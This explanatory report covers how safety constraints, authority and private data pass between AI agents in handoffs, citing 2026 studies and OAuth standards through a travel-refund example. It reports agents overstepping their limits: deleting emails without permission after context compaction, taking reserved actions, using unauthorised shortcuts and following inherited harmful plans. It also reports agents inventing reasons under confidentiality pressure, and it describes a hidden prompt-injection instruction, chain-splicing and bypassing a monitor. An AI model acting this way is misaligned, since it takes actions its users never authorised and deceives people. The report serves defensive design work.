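Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the wider problem constraint drift, the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" as work proceeds. A constraint has this force if it is available when an agent acts, it is tied to the agent's authority, the action's effects can be checked against it, and enough evidence remains to show afterwards why the action was permissible. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They mainly argue for treating constraints as explicit data that software checks before each critical action, but several experiments from 2026 have measured the drift itself.

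Summaries lose restrictions more readily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 36 cases that contained both useful facts and restrictions on who could see them. In summaries of up to 25 words, three models scored 0.97 or higher for keeping the facts, but only 0.56 to 0.69 for keeping the restrictions, where 1 would mean that every restriction was kept word for word. Between a quarter and two fifths of the restrictions were left out entirely.

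A separate test varied the wording of the limit that the receiver saw. With no limit, the three models disclosed the protected fact in 35 to 44 of 48 runs. "Use discretion" reduced this only to 18 to 35 runs, while a polite request to consider not disclosing the fact reduced it to 2 to 6, and a plain statement that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2 or 3. These counts cover exact disclosures and close equivalents. A second detector that also counted paraphrases found more leaks but the same sharp drop. Politeness did little harm as long as the receiver could tell which action to avoid. "Approval to follow" has the same weakness as "use discretion" because it mentions a concern but doesn't specify an action.

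A single agent can also lose a constraint when its conversation becomes too long and software replaces the history with a summary, in effect making the agent hand the task to itself. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), asking an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

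The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the text explains much, but not all, of the problem. In a larger test with other constraints, the summarising methods kept 17% of them on average. The researchers then had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which they attached to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints.

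### What happens along a chain

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the loss of a constraint happens at once, rather than a little each time work is passed on. The study used 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, for example by asking for a draft of a referral letter while the tool that would fax it was also available. A supervising agent divided up the work and passed parts of it to agents below it. This is delegation rather than a handoff, but the limits are passed on in the same kind of text.

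Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one layer of supervision and 19.8% with three. In all of these arrangements, more than 70% of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies had more agents further down that could act on a faulty instruction, but they did not lose constraints more often. They also made more handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not account for the increase.

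Agents can also exceed their limits without any handoff. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), the more capable models exceeded theirs at rates of 0.43 to 0.61 on tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The low figure for single agents in *MasDrift* therefore depends on its tasks and does not show that an agent working alone is safe.

A bad handoff can go unnoticed when the receiving model is careful. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the constraint in 44.7% of runs, the most of any model tested, but in hierarchies they carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the work below it, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. The true rate of lost constraints may be higher than reported, because the AI judge that identified them missed about one in six of the losses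 that human labelers marked.

The same study compared two ways to protect the user's limits. In one, a separate component checked every pending action against the original request. In the other, the limits passed down the chain, and each agent could narrow them but never widen them. Passing the limits down prevented every reserved action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the steps the tasks required, because agents narrowed the limits too far. The check against the original request blocked at most 3.5% of required steps and reduced reserved actions without eliminating them. These figures assume that the user immediately approves every request for confirmation, which a busy supervisor won't do.

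### Would a form be enough?

The evidence is mixed on whether a form with separate fields helps conditions and prohibitions keep their force. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues passed requests with two mandatory requirements through several agents. A small Qwen model violated a requirement in 62.5% of its final decisions with free text and in 56.2% with a structured list.

The researchers then made the first agent list each requirement, quoted word for word from the request, with a condition that software could test. The software checked the final decision against this list. Violations fell to 14.6%, mainly because the system declined to decide in more than a third of cases, and its share of correct decisions hardly changed. When the researchers supplied a correct list themselves, violations fell to zero, so the remaining errors came from the agent that had extracted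 the requirements. With two other models, digitally signed lists of this kind did slightly worse than the plain structured list.

A form can also make a doubtful entry look settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent commits to one answer because a field or tool call requires one, and later agents treat that answer as established. In the travel case, if the agent had inferred the approval from a friendly message, a field marked "approved: yes" would be worse than a vague sentence.

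For the refund, the supervisor's note could read: "STOP. Do not pay the $1,200 refund until the duty supervisor has approved this amount for this booking. Until then, keep the refund prepared and tell the customer the decision is pending." Later senders should copy this text unchanged, even if they shorten the rest of the note. Whoever is about to pay should look up the approval itself.

The approval has to be passed on as reliably as the blocker was. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents bank-compliance cases in which one agent had to pass a finding to another. The deciding agent failed to escalate the case when a sign of risk was lost, and escalated needlessly when the lost finding cleared the customer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 22 of 26 such findings in the arrangement with the most handoffs, while GPT-4.1 mini lost one of 18. The agents handled only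 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, so these rates are a weak guide to how often this happens in practice. But the refund approval could easily be lost in the same way. If the supervisor approves the refund at 17:10 and the next note still mentions only the blocker, the night shift will hold money that the customer should already have. The entry that lifts the blocker should therefore name the amount, the booking, the person who approved the refund and the time of approval.

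## How much authority does the receiver get, and for how long?

Suppose the supervisor approves the 1,200-dollar refund. The agent that prepared it could pay out no more than 500 dollars, so her authority can't have come from the agent. The company had already given her role a higher limit, say 2,000 dollars, and the handoff only put the case in front of her.

A person who takes over a case is bound by the conditions attached to the task, but not by limits that apply only to the agent. She must still respect a customer's refusal to travel overnight, for example, or a company policy that allows refunds only to the original card. If the handoff note lists both kinds of restriction as "limits", she could believe that she may not approve a refund that only the agent was barred from approving, or that she may ignore the customer's refusal.

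A service or a second agent that acts on the first agent's behalf should get less. It should receive only what the sender was allowed to do, and only the part of it that the remaining task needs. In set notation:

R = A ∩ T

A is the set of actions the sender was allowed to take, T is the set the remaining task needs, and R, their overlap, is what the receiver may do. For the payments service, each action is a refund with a booking and an amount:

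- A: refunds of up to 500 dollars on any booking
- T: one refund of 1,200 dollars on this booking

No refund belongs to both sets, so R is empty and the payments service may not pay anything on the agent's authority. It shouldn't pay 500 dollars as a compromise either, since nobody asked for that refund. Once the supervisor approves, her authority replaces the agent's in the formula. She can approve refunds of up to 2,000 dollars, but the only one in T is the 1,200 dollar refund on this booking. The service still may not pay 1,300 dollars or refund another customer, even though her role lets her approve both.

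Writing down T is the difficult part. A refund is easy to specify, but a goal like "get the customer home" is not. If T is too wide, the receiver gets powers it doesn't need. If it is too narrow, the work stops, as sometimes happened in *MasDrift* when agents narrowed the limits themselves.

### The confused deputy

The formula does not include the payments service's own power to move money. The service can probably pay any amount from the company's account. If it checks only the evening agent's identity and the account balance, it will pay the 1,200 dollars without the supervisor's approval, even though nobody has stolen a key or broken into a system. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a party with wide powers is led to use them for someone who lacks them. To avoid it, the service has to check each request against the requester's authority, not its own.

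Agents that read text from strangers are especially exposed to hidden instructions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a developer whose planning agent assigns one agent to read documents and another to change code. One document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent may try to follow it, but the software blocks the push because that agent only has permission to read.

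The planning agent could still become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. If it trusts a misleading report from the reading agent, it might authorise the coding agent. Every check would then pass, because a valid chain of permissions would lead back to Alice. Separate permissions limit how many agents can do harm, but they don't help the planning agent judge whether the request is a good one.

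A supervisor can become a confused deputy in the same way. If a customer persuades the agent that the fare was 1,200 dollars when it was 700, and the supervisor approves the refund without checking, she has used her authority for someone with no right to the money. Escalation always carries this risk because it passes a request from a party with less authority to one with more. The supervisor needs the evidence for the amount as well as the power to approve it.

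*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes keeping the user's credentials on a server that uses them on the agents' behalf. An agent holds only a short-lived token for particular operations and sees only the results. According to Sweeney, this removes the confused deputy problem with respect to credential theft. But a misled agent can still request anything its token covers, and the server will carry it out, so the token has to be narrow even if nobody can steal the credentials.

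### Acting for someone or as someone

The payments service must know who is making a request, and for whom, to judge it by the requester's authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent's token makes it indistinguishable from the supervisor within the rights the token grants. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it acts for her.

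OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people authorise an application to act for them without giving it their password. Token exchange is an extension of it. After the supervisor's approval, the evening agent could use it as follows:

1. The agent sends the company's authorisation server two tokens, one identifying the supervisor and one identifying itself.
2. It specifies where it wants to use the new token, here the payments service, and which rights it wants.
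3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. The supervisor's token may contain a "may_act" entry naming who is allowed to act for her.
4. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token with the supervisor as subject, the agent as actor, and an expiry time.

The agent then presents the new token to the payments service, which can see both identities. With impersonation, the company's records might show only that the supervisor paid the refund, and she would have to prove that an agent did it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, warns that companies using unmodified OAuth often resort to impersonation, where the agent reuses the person's token, or to broad keys that never change. Both practices make it harder to establish who did what.

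If the agent passes the work on, the next exchange can nest the earlier actor inside the new one, so the outermost actor is the one making the current request. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses this method for agents that reach company tools through a single gateway, and each further agent adds one level.

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues explicitly allows nested actors, so a token can record the original chain. The authorisation server decides whether to issue such a token, so the record exists only where a company has set it up. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different protocol, overstates the problem when it claims that token exchange leaves no record of the chain.

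### A recorded chain can still be too wide

A complete record of the chain doesn't limit what the last party may do. Under the OAuth standard, a service that receives a token may base its decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the token's nested history, are "informational only". If the first agent had a limit of 500 dollars, the payments service must not take that limit from the history, so the new token has to include it in its main entries.

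Nor does token exchange guarantee that rights shrink along the way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can request, and may receive, wider rights than the party before it held. The paper proposes that software enforce this condition at every step:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

K is the set of permissions a party holds, and ⊆ means that the next party can hold only permissions that the previous party held. The set can stay the same or shrink.

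Sweeney's draft is stricter and requires each new set of permissions to be smaller than the last. This suits a manager agent that gives a helper one small job. It suits a handoff less well, because an evening agent that takes over the rest of the case may need every permission the first agent still had, and the rule would remove at least one. The company can avoid this by giving the evening agent its own grant instead of deriving one from the first agent's.

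Agents in a chain can together do more than intended even if none passes on more authority than it received. Suppose the first agent refunds 500 dollars and passes the case on with its 500-dollar limit intact. The evening agent refunds another 500 dollars, and the night agent refunds 200. The customer has received 1,200 dollars without any approval, although each agent stayed within its limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this gap in existing standards, which do not make a permission depend on what the agent has already done. Song (2026) makes the related point that when an authorisation server approves a group of agents one by one, nothing limits their combined authority.

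What should pass to the receiver here is the remaining allowance. If the limit applies to the whole case, then:

remaining allowance = 500 dollars − refunds already paid

The payments service should keep this count itself, because two agents with separate notes could both believe that the full amount is still available.

Permissions that are each reasonable may also be unsafe in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email, which together allow it to send a confidential document to an outsider. Computing the intersection for each permission separately would not reveal this. The contract has to include a rule against the combination, and the software has to check that rule when the agent sends the email.

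### Signed records and permission graphs

If an agent in the middle of a chain is compromised, even the record may be false. Sweeney describes a weakness called chain splicing, reported to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. The compromised agent submits two tokens from different cases, and the authorisation server accepts them and issues a correctly signed token for a delegation that never took place. In the travel company, such a token could combine the supervisor's approval in one case with an agent from another.

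Sweeney's remedy is a signed receipt for every step. Each receipt identifies the old token, the new token, both agents and the permissions passed on, so a checker can follow the receipts back to the person who gave consent. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a verifiable delegation chain into the access token. *HDP* (2026) keeps a separate record that each party can add to but nobody can remove anything from. A receiver can verify this record without contacting a server.

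Other designs let an agent narrow its own token. The holder of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, can add a restriction before passing the token on, without returning to the issuer. The first agent could add "this booking only" to its refund permission. Tomašev and colleagues build their proposed delegation tokens on this idea. Such offline tokens are useful when the receiver belongs to another company or the authorisation server is unreachable. Sweeney's design instead involves a server at every step, so that it can check each narrowed token and stop the whole chain at once if the user withdraws permission.

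Some proposals also try to establish which agent is at the end of the chain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a time-limited delegation from a human with a digital identity tied to the agent's model and behaviour, to detect an operator who registers one model and later swaps in another. The travel company would face a milder version of this problem if its supplier replaced the model behind the evening agent.

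Ibrahim and Li's software stores people, agents, permissions and delegations as a graph, and looks for a valid path through it whenever an agent asks to do something. An agent gets access only if someone with access has authorised it, directly or through other agents, and it has an active session in the right part of the organisation. It loses access if the delegation expires or the session ends.

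They distinguish six types of delegation. The examples from the travel company are invented.

| Type | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The agent may do anything the supervisor may do |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | Refunds on this booking |
| Conditional | A condition must hold | Only if the airline has cancelled the flight |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of further delegations | The evening agent may not pass the permission on |
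| Temporal | A time limit | Until 18:00 |
| Group | Several people must agree | Two supervisors for refunds above 5,000 dollars |

The types of delegation can be combined. For the refund, the evening agent's authority needs at least a defined scope, a time limit and a ban on passing it on. Full delegation amounts to impersonation and would give the agent far more authority than the case requires.

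Ibrahim and Li prove that every permission an agent receives under their model traces back to a human who holds that permission. They don't prove that permissions narrow at each step, because what counts as narrower depends on the field. They leave that definition to whoever writes the policy. The travel company's policy writer would have to specify, for instance, whether permission to issue a voucher is narrower than permission to issue a refund.

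The tests measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 stored relations. In the largest test, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with a little over 5 without the agents. The average roughly doubled in the larger tests because some checks were much slower. The checks are fast enough for a refund, but the tests don't show whether companies would write the right permissions into the graph.

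### The state of the standards

Most of these proposals are still far from becoming standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, gave its OAuth working group a new charter in June 2026. The group's work programme, set out in IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol*, now includes authorising automated agents that work for users, including when they act across several organisations.

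According to Sweeney, the group has several dozen individual drafts to choose from, each dealing with some part of agent identity or delegation. At a meeting on 1 June, one participant complained that there were too many for one person to read (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. Sweeney's protocol is an individual draft, as is the proposal by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, which had no formal standing in the IETF's process when its June version, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026), appeared.

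A second IETF group, which works on identities for software, met on 3 June to discuss agents and was discussing whether to adopt a broader framework. The framework's current version is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. It describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Sweeney notes that it leaves the mechanics of delegation to OAuth.

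The IETF has also approved a method for carrying a user's identity from one organisation's systems to another's. Sweeney says it preserves the identity but doesn't restrict what each party along the way may do. *AI Identity* describes similar work by the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in across websites. The foundation's on-behalf-of flows use token exchange to keep the user and the agent separate. The same review found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain of delegation.

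Smaller inconsistencies remain. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of OAuth token lack a common way to represent who is acting for whom. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe the same weakness in audit logs. A company that hands cases to another firm's agents can still rely on standards to identify the parties, but it has to agree with that firm on how permissions narrow.

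### When the reason for a permission ends

Tokens usually expire after a set time. In an example from the OAuth standard, the new token lasts 60 seconds. Sweeney recommends 15 minutes and allows up to an hour. A 15-minute token issued when the agent handed over the travel case at 16:40 would have expired before the supervisor opened it at 17:10. A token that lasted until midnight would still work hours after the refund had gone out. Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the old one, so the first agent may keep its access after the evening agent gets its own.

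A permission can instead end when the reason for it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with coding agents. Its system, PORTICO, places a monitor between the agent and its tools. A written contract for each task specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end a temporary permission.

In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. It starts in a file that handles requests and later needs to change a second file, which converts data for storage or transmission. The contract allows access to the second file only if the agent asks for it.

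| What happens | The monitor's decision | Can the agent use the second file afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | It may use the first file and its tests | No |
| It tries to read notes on packaging | Refused, because the task never needs them | No |
| It requests the second file | Granted | Yes, from the next step |
| It reads and edits the second file | Allowed | Yes |
| The tests pass | The monitor ends the permission | No |
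| The agent tries to use its old permission | Refused | No |
| It tries the packaging notes again | Refused | No |

The agent can't end or extend a permission by claiming that it has finished. The monitor accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test it started, a change of phase in the surrounding software, or a decision by an authenticated person. For the refund, a suitable event would be the payments service's confirmation that the money had gone out, rather than a "refund done" line in the agent's notes.

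Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. In ten runs with each version, the agents completed their tasks and stayed within the contract while they worked. Afterwards, they tried to reread a file they should no longer have had permission to read. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten.

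These tests are small, and the result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws permissions will accept their reuse. The comparison shows that ending the permissions caused the difference and didn't stop these tasks from succeeding, but not how often an agent would try to reuse an old permission in ordinary work. Further sets of six cases each tested changes to files, changes to a project's version history, and network connections. In each set, PORTICO again carried out none of the late actions, and the other version carried out all six.

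The guarantee also depends on every action passing through the monitor. An agent with a second route to the same file, such as an unmonitored command line, could ignore the contract. At the travel company, PORTICO's method would fail if the agent could also issue refunds through the airline's website. Ending the permission also won't stop an action already under way unless the monitor checks the permission again just before the action takes effect.

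Ending permissions causes some tasks to fail. On 37 coding tasks, many of which required temporary access, agents succeeded in 87% of runs with PORTICO and 97% with a fixed list of permissions, with five runs per task. Some runs with the fixed list went beyond what the task allowed, but none with PORTICO did. When agents had only their starting permissions and couldn't request more, success fell to 21%. The gap was larger in 42 additional runs on real software projects, where agents succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that never withdrew permissions. Some contracts had ended a permission too early, and others offered no way to renew it.

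A travel company would face the same trade-off. If the permission to refund ends when the payments service accepts the order, and the bank rejects the transfer an hour later, the evening agent can't try again. The contract should specify who can renew the permission in that case, or the customer will be left waiting for a refund that the company believes it has paid.

### Renewing authority when the agent changes

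A permission may also stop being justified when it passes to a new holder. The company may have tested its first agent on hundreds of refund cases before giving it a 500-dollar limit. If the evening agent runs on a different model or reads customer emails that the first one never saw, those tests are weak evidence of how it will use the same limit.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose two separate checks for such changes. The first concerns the agent and its situation. When the company grants a permission, it lists the changes that the permission may survive, such as a new set of instructions or a move to another phase of the task. If any other change occurs, the monitor suspends the permission. The second check limits the size of the permission:

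active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The ceiling is the most the grant can allow, and only a new grant from the user can replace it. Below the ceiling, the system may reduce the agent's authority at any time and increase it if the agent meets conditions set in advance. The company might start the agent at 200 dollars and raise that to 500 after a month without errors. Even a perfect record wouldn't let the agent pay 1,200 dollars, because that is above the ceiling.

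An action can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the evening agent wants to refund 50 dollars. The amount is far below the ceiling, but if the grant didn't provide for a change of model, the agent isn't allowed to pay it until the company renews the permission. The permission can also need renewal when the same agent moves to a new phase of the work, such as from preparing a refund to paying it.

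Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceilings its users have set, however much it changes. Like PORTICO, the proof assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor. It also assumes that no action does more than the monitor predicts. The result is theoretical, with no experiment. The ceilings don't prevent mistakes within them, so an agent could still refund 500 dollars to the wrong customer.

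A supervisor who had to renew every permission by hand would probably start rubber-stamping them, a problem AWS warns about. The company can let software issue new permissions for actions that its policy already allows the evening agent to take, and ask the supervisor only about the others. In the travel case, the software could give the evening agent its own new permission to call the customer, and the supervisor would decide whether to allow the refund.

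### An inherited plan is not a permission

The case log may also contain the first agent's plan to pay the refund, call the customer and let the hotel email go out. The plan shows what the first agent intended, but not that the first agent was allowed to take every step or that the evening agent is allowed to take any of them.

An agent may still be inclined to continue the work it inherits. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that, in constructed tests, agents followed a harmful course more often when they inherited it as work in progress than when they were directly asked to follow it.

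PORTICO separates what an agent remembers from what it may do. After an agent's permission to edit a file ends, the file's name may remain in the conversation and the agent may still plan to edit it, but the monitor refuses the edit. Software can likewise check each step of an inherited plan against the receiver's current permissions before carrying it out. This also catches steps that were legitimate when the first agent planned them. If the supervisor has since booked the customer into another hotel, the evening agent needs a new decision about the old room, even though the first agent was authorized to reserve it.

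For the refund, the permission that replaces the plan could read: "On the duty supervisor's authority, the evening agent may order one refund of $1,200 on this booking, to the original card. This permission ends when the payments service confirms payment, or at 22:00. The agent may not pass it on. If the payment fails, ask the supervisor on duty." If the night agent takes over the case before the refund is sent, it has to obtain its own permission. The supervisor's recorded approval may justify that permission, but the evening agent can't give it.

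## Which data may travel with the task?

To send the 1,200 dollars, the payments service needs only the booking, the amount, the original card and proof of the supervisor's approval. The agent's case file holds far more. Suppose the customer mentioned that their mother is travelling with them, that she can't climb stairs because she is recovering from hip surgery, and that the family complained about another trip last year. The supervisor may want some of this before calling. The payments service needs none of it, and the hotel only needs to know that one guest wants a room that can be reached without stairs.

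Receivers often do better with a fuller record, but every extra item discloses something about the customer or about someone who never dealt with the company. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent sends too much. It may include leftovers from an earlier task, such as last year's complaint, or details irrelevant to the current one, such as the mother's date of birth. It may also send relevant information in more detail than necessary, such as telling the hotel about hip surgery when "no stairs" would do.

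Permission to read data doesn't include permission to send it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. The paper points out that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, not which information it may put into the call, so permission to email the hotel doesn't determine what the email may contain.

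### Copies and access

The sender can copy data into the handoff or let the receiver look it up where it is stored. The receiver can use a copy even when the sender's systems are down, but the company can't take a copy back once it has been received, as with the 17:30 email to the hotel.

When the handoff grants access, the data stay in the booking system, and the supervisor opens the record when she needs it. The company can log what she opens and withdraw her access later, although she may remember or copy what she saw. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes this arrangement for agents inside a company. An agent's access depends partly on the permissions in the source system and on which connections administrators have switched on.

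Whichever the company chooses, the sender usually still has its own record of the conversation, because handing over a digital file, unlike a paper one, normally gives the recipient a copy.

### What agent frameworks pass on by default

OpenAI's *Handoffs* says that in the company's development kit, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets an input filter, a function that takes the history and returns an edited version. The developer can also require the sending agent to supply a particular item, such as the reason for an escalation, but this doesn't shorten the history.

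One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. In the travel case, it would remove the agent's searches for nearer hotels and its fare-rule check, which the evening agent could use, but leave the remark about the surgery. The UK AI Security Institute offers a similar filter in Inspect, its software for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, that filter is meant to stop agents from getting confused about which tools they have. A developer who wants to protect the customer's privacy has to write a different filter.

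Inspect can also filter what the receiving agent returns. One built-in option adds only that agent's last message to the shared conversation, so a specialist could return an answer without including everything it read to produce it.

Docker's *Handoff Tool* distinguishes a handoff, in which the receiving agent takes over the conversation, from transfer_task, which delegates only a sub-task. transfer_task suits the refund better because the payments service has no reason to join the customer's conversation. The sender still has to keep the sub-task description short.

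### How much leaks between agents?

Companies often check what an agent tells the customer, but not what it tells other agents. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested how much such a check would miss. They wrote 1,000 cases from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical case gave the agents a file with 29 private fields, three of which experts in that area of work had judged necessary for the task.

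Each of five models worked through every case twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that passed work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers counted a leak whenever any unnecessary field appeared in the place they were checking.

| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
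| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |

With two agents, the final answer leaked less often than with one, but the messages between the agents did not. In 41.7% of all runs, the answer contained no leak while a message or the shared memory did. A company that checked only answers would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs with any leak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in messages in 28.1% of its runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%, though newer models have since replaced both.

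The exact leak rates deserve little trust. Half of the cases included an attack, and El Yagoubi and colleagues use this to explain why messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs in a separate test without attacks. But the rate was 69.3% in the main experiment's cases without attacks, so attacks can't explain the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about whether an internal message may include a field that the task needs. In another subset without attacks, final answers leaked more often (48%) than the internal channels (31%). A filter on the final answer cut leaks there to 1% but left the internal channels at 31%. The experiment does therefore show that a final answer without leaks is poor evidence that the handoff didn't leak data.

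A leak in this experiment was also milder than a breach, because the second agent belonged to the same system and no outsider received the data. The equivalent at the travel company would be the evening agent reading about the surgery. That would be more serious if another firm ran the agent or if the agent later wrote to the hotel.

### Instructions, redaction and lists of permitted readers

The simplest protection is to tell the agent what to keep private. *Trilemma* (2026) tested this with office agents that knew of a private wish not to work with a certain colleague. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents disclosed it. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strong one to 1%, but the agents also became more deceptive. If the hotel asked why the guest needed a room without stairs, an agent with a strong instruction might invent a reason. The contract should give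 it an honest answer, such as "I can't share that."

Software can instead delete sensitive phrases before the receiver sees them, though a filter that deletes "hip surgery" may well leave "medical reasons" in place. Wang and colleagues, whose *Facts Without Rules* showed how summaries lose restrictions, also tested deleting a list of forbidden phrases. This removed every exact match in 288 outputs from each of two models, but two outside annotators who read a sample of 130 outputs agreed that 10 still disclosed the secret in other words.

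A list of permitted readers attached to each fact worked much better. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 tests each, and a Qwen model leaked in four. But the researchers had written the lists themselves. When they listed the wrong readers for 5% of the facts, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in two or three of the 48 tests. At 30%, the same two models leaked in 11 to 15. Reversing the lists made all three models leak about as often as with no restriction.

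Somebody therefore has to fill in the list correctly, and the agents can't be relied on to do it unprompted. They added a restriction in only three of the 40 handoffs where nobody had stated one. The best time to record who may see the mother's condition is probably when the customer mentions it, because the agent can still ask then, whereas by the evening the only evidence may be a summary.

### What a person types during a takeover

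Data can also flow from the person to the agent. Suppose the supervisor takes over the agent's browser to sign in to the hotel's booking site and then lets the agent continue. The agent needs the signed-in session but not her password.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer and pauses when it reaches a supported sign-in page. The user enters the username and password in a secure form, which sends them straight to the remote browser. The model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. ChatGPT then resumes the task in the signed-in session, so it can still use the account. The session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data.

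The sign-in form is separate from a full takeover, in which the user controls the browser because ChatGPT is stuck or because the user asked to. OpenAI's page includes no promise about what the model sees of other things the user types during a takeover. OpenAI was more specific about an earlier product, since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, that product took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser and didn't capture passwords or other sensitive data that the user entered by hand.

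Even that rule applies only while the person is in control. If the supervisor enters the mother's passport number in a guest form and returns control with the form still open, the agent's next screenshot would presumably show the number. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, though ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. The supervisor should submit or close the form before returning control, and tell the agent only that the guest details are complete.

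### What the sender keeps

Filtering a handoff leaves the sender's records unchanged. OpenAI lets developers shorten what the next agent's model receives while keeping the full session history. This is often useful because the company may need the history to answer a complaint or write a better handoff note later. But the remark about the surgery may still be in the company's records even if the evening agent's copy of the case omits it.

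With the discontinued ChatGPT agent, chats and screenshots stayed in the user's history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The user had to separately clear cookies, the small files that can keep a browser signed in.

Information from a record may survive in material derived from it after the record is deleted. If the travel company deletes the conversation, details of the mother's surgery may remain in a summary, in the evening agent's memory or in a search index. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a review of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. The review found much more research on collecting and retrieving information than on giving it up.

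It makes sense for the travel company to keep the log but end the first agent's access to it. The company could store the log in a restricted archive until a fixed date, with a list of the notes and memories that software derived from it, so that the company can delete those too.

### Duties under the GDPR

If the company offers its services to people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the case file. Two principles in Article 5 bear directly on a handoff. Purpose limitation requires the company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Because the data must be adequate, the company doesn't have to withhold information the supervisor needs to help the customer.

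How much the company may pass on depends heavily on how it describes the purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that companies tend to choose broad purposes such as "improving services", and suggests tying the limit to the task the user authorised. An agent has no reason to mention last year's complaint if its task is "find a room for tonight", but it might if the purpose is "customer care".

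Article 25 requires the company to set up its systems so that, by default, they process only the data each purpose needs. The rule also covers how long the company stores the data and who can access them. A framework that passes on the whole conversation by default is hard to reconcile with this rule unless the receiver needs all of it. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite Article 25 when they count unnecessary sharing between a company's own agents as a leak. Information about the mother's surgery is health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly.

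The GDPR gives different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which process it on a controller's behalf. The travel company is a controller and the supervisor works for it, so passing her the case doesn't bring in another controller or processor, but the limits on how the data is used and how much is shared still apply.

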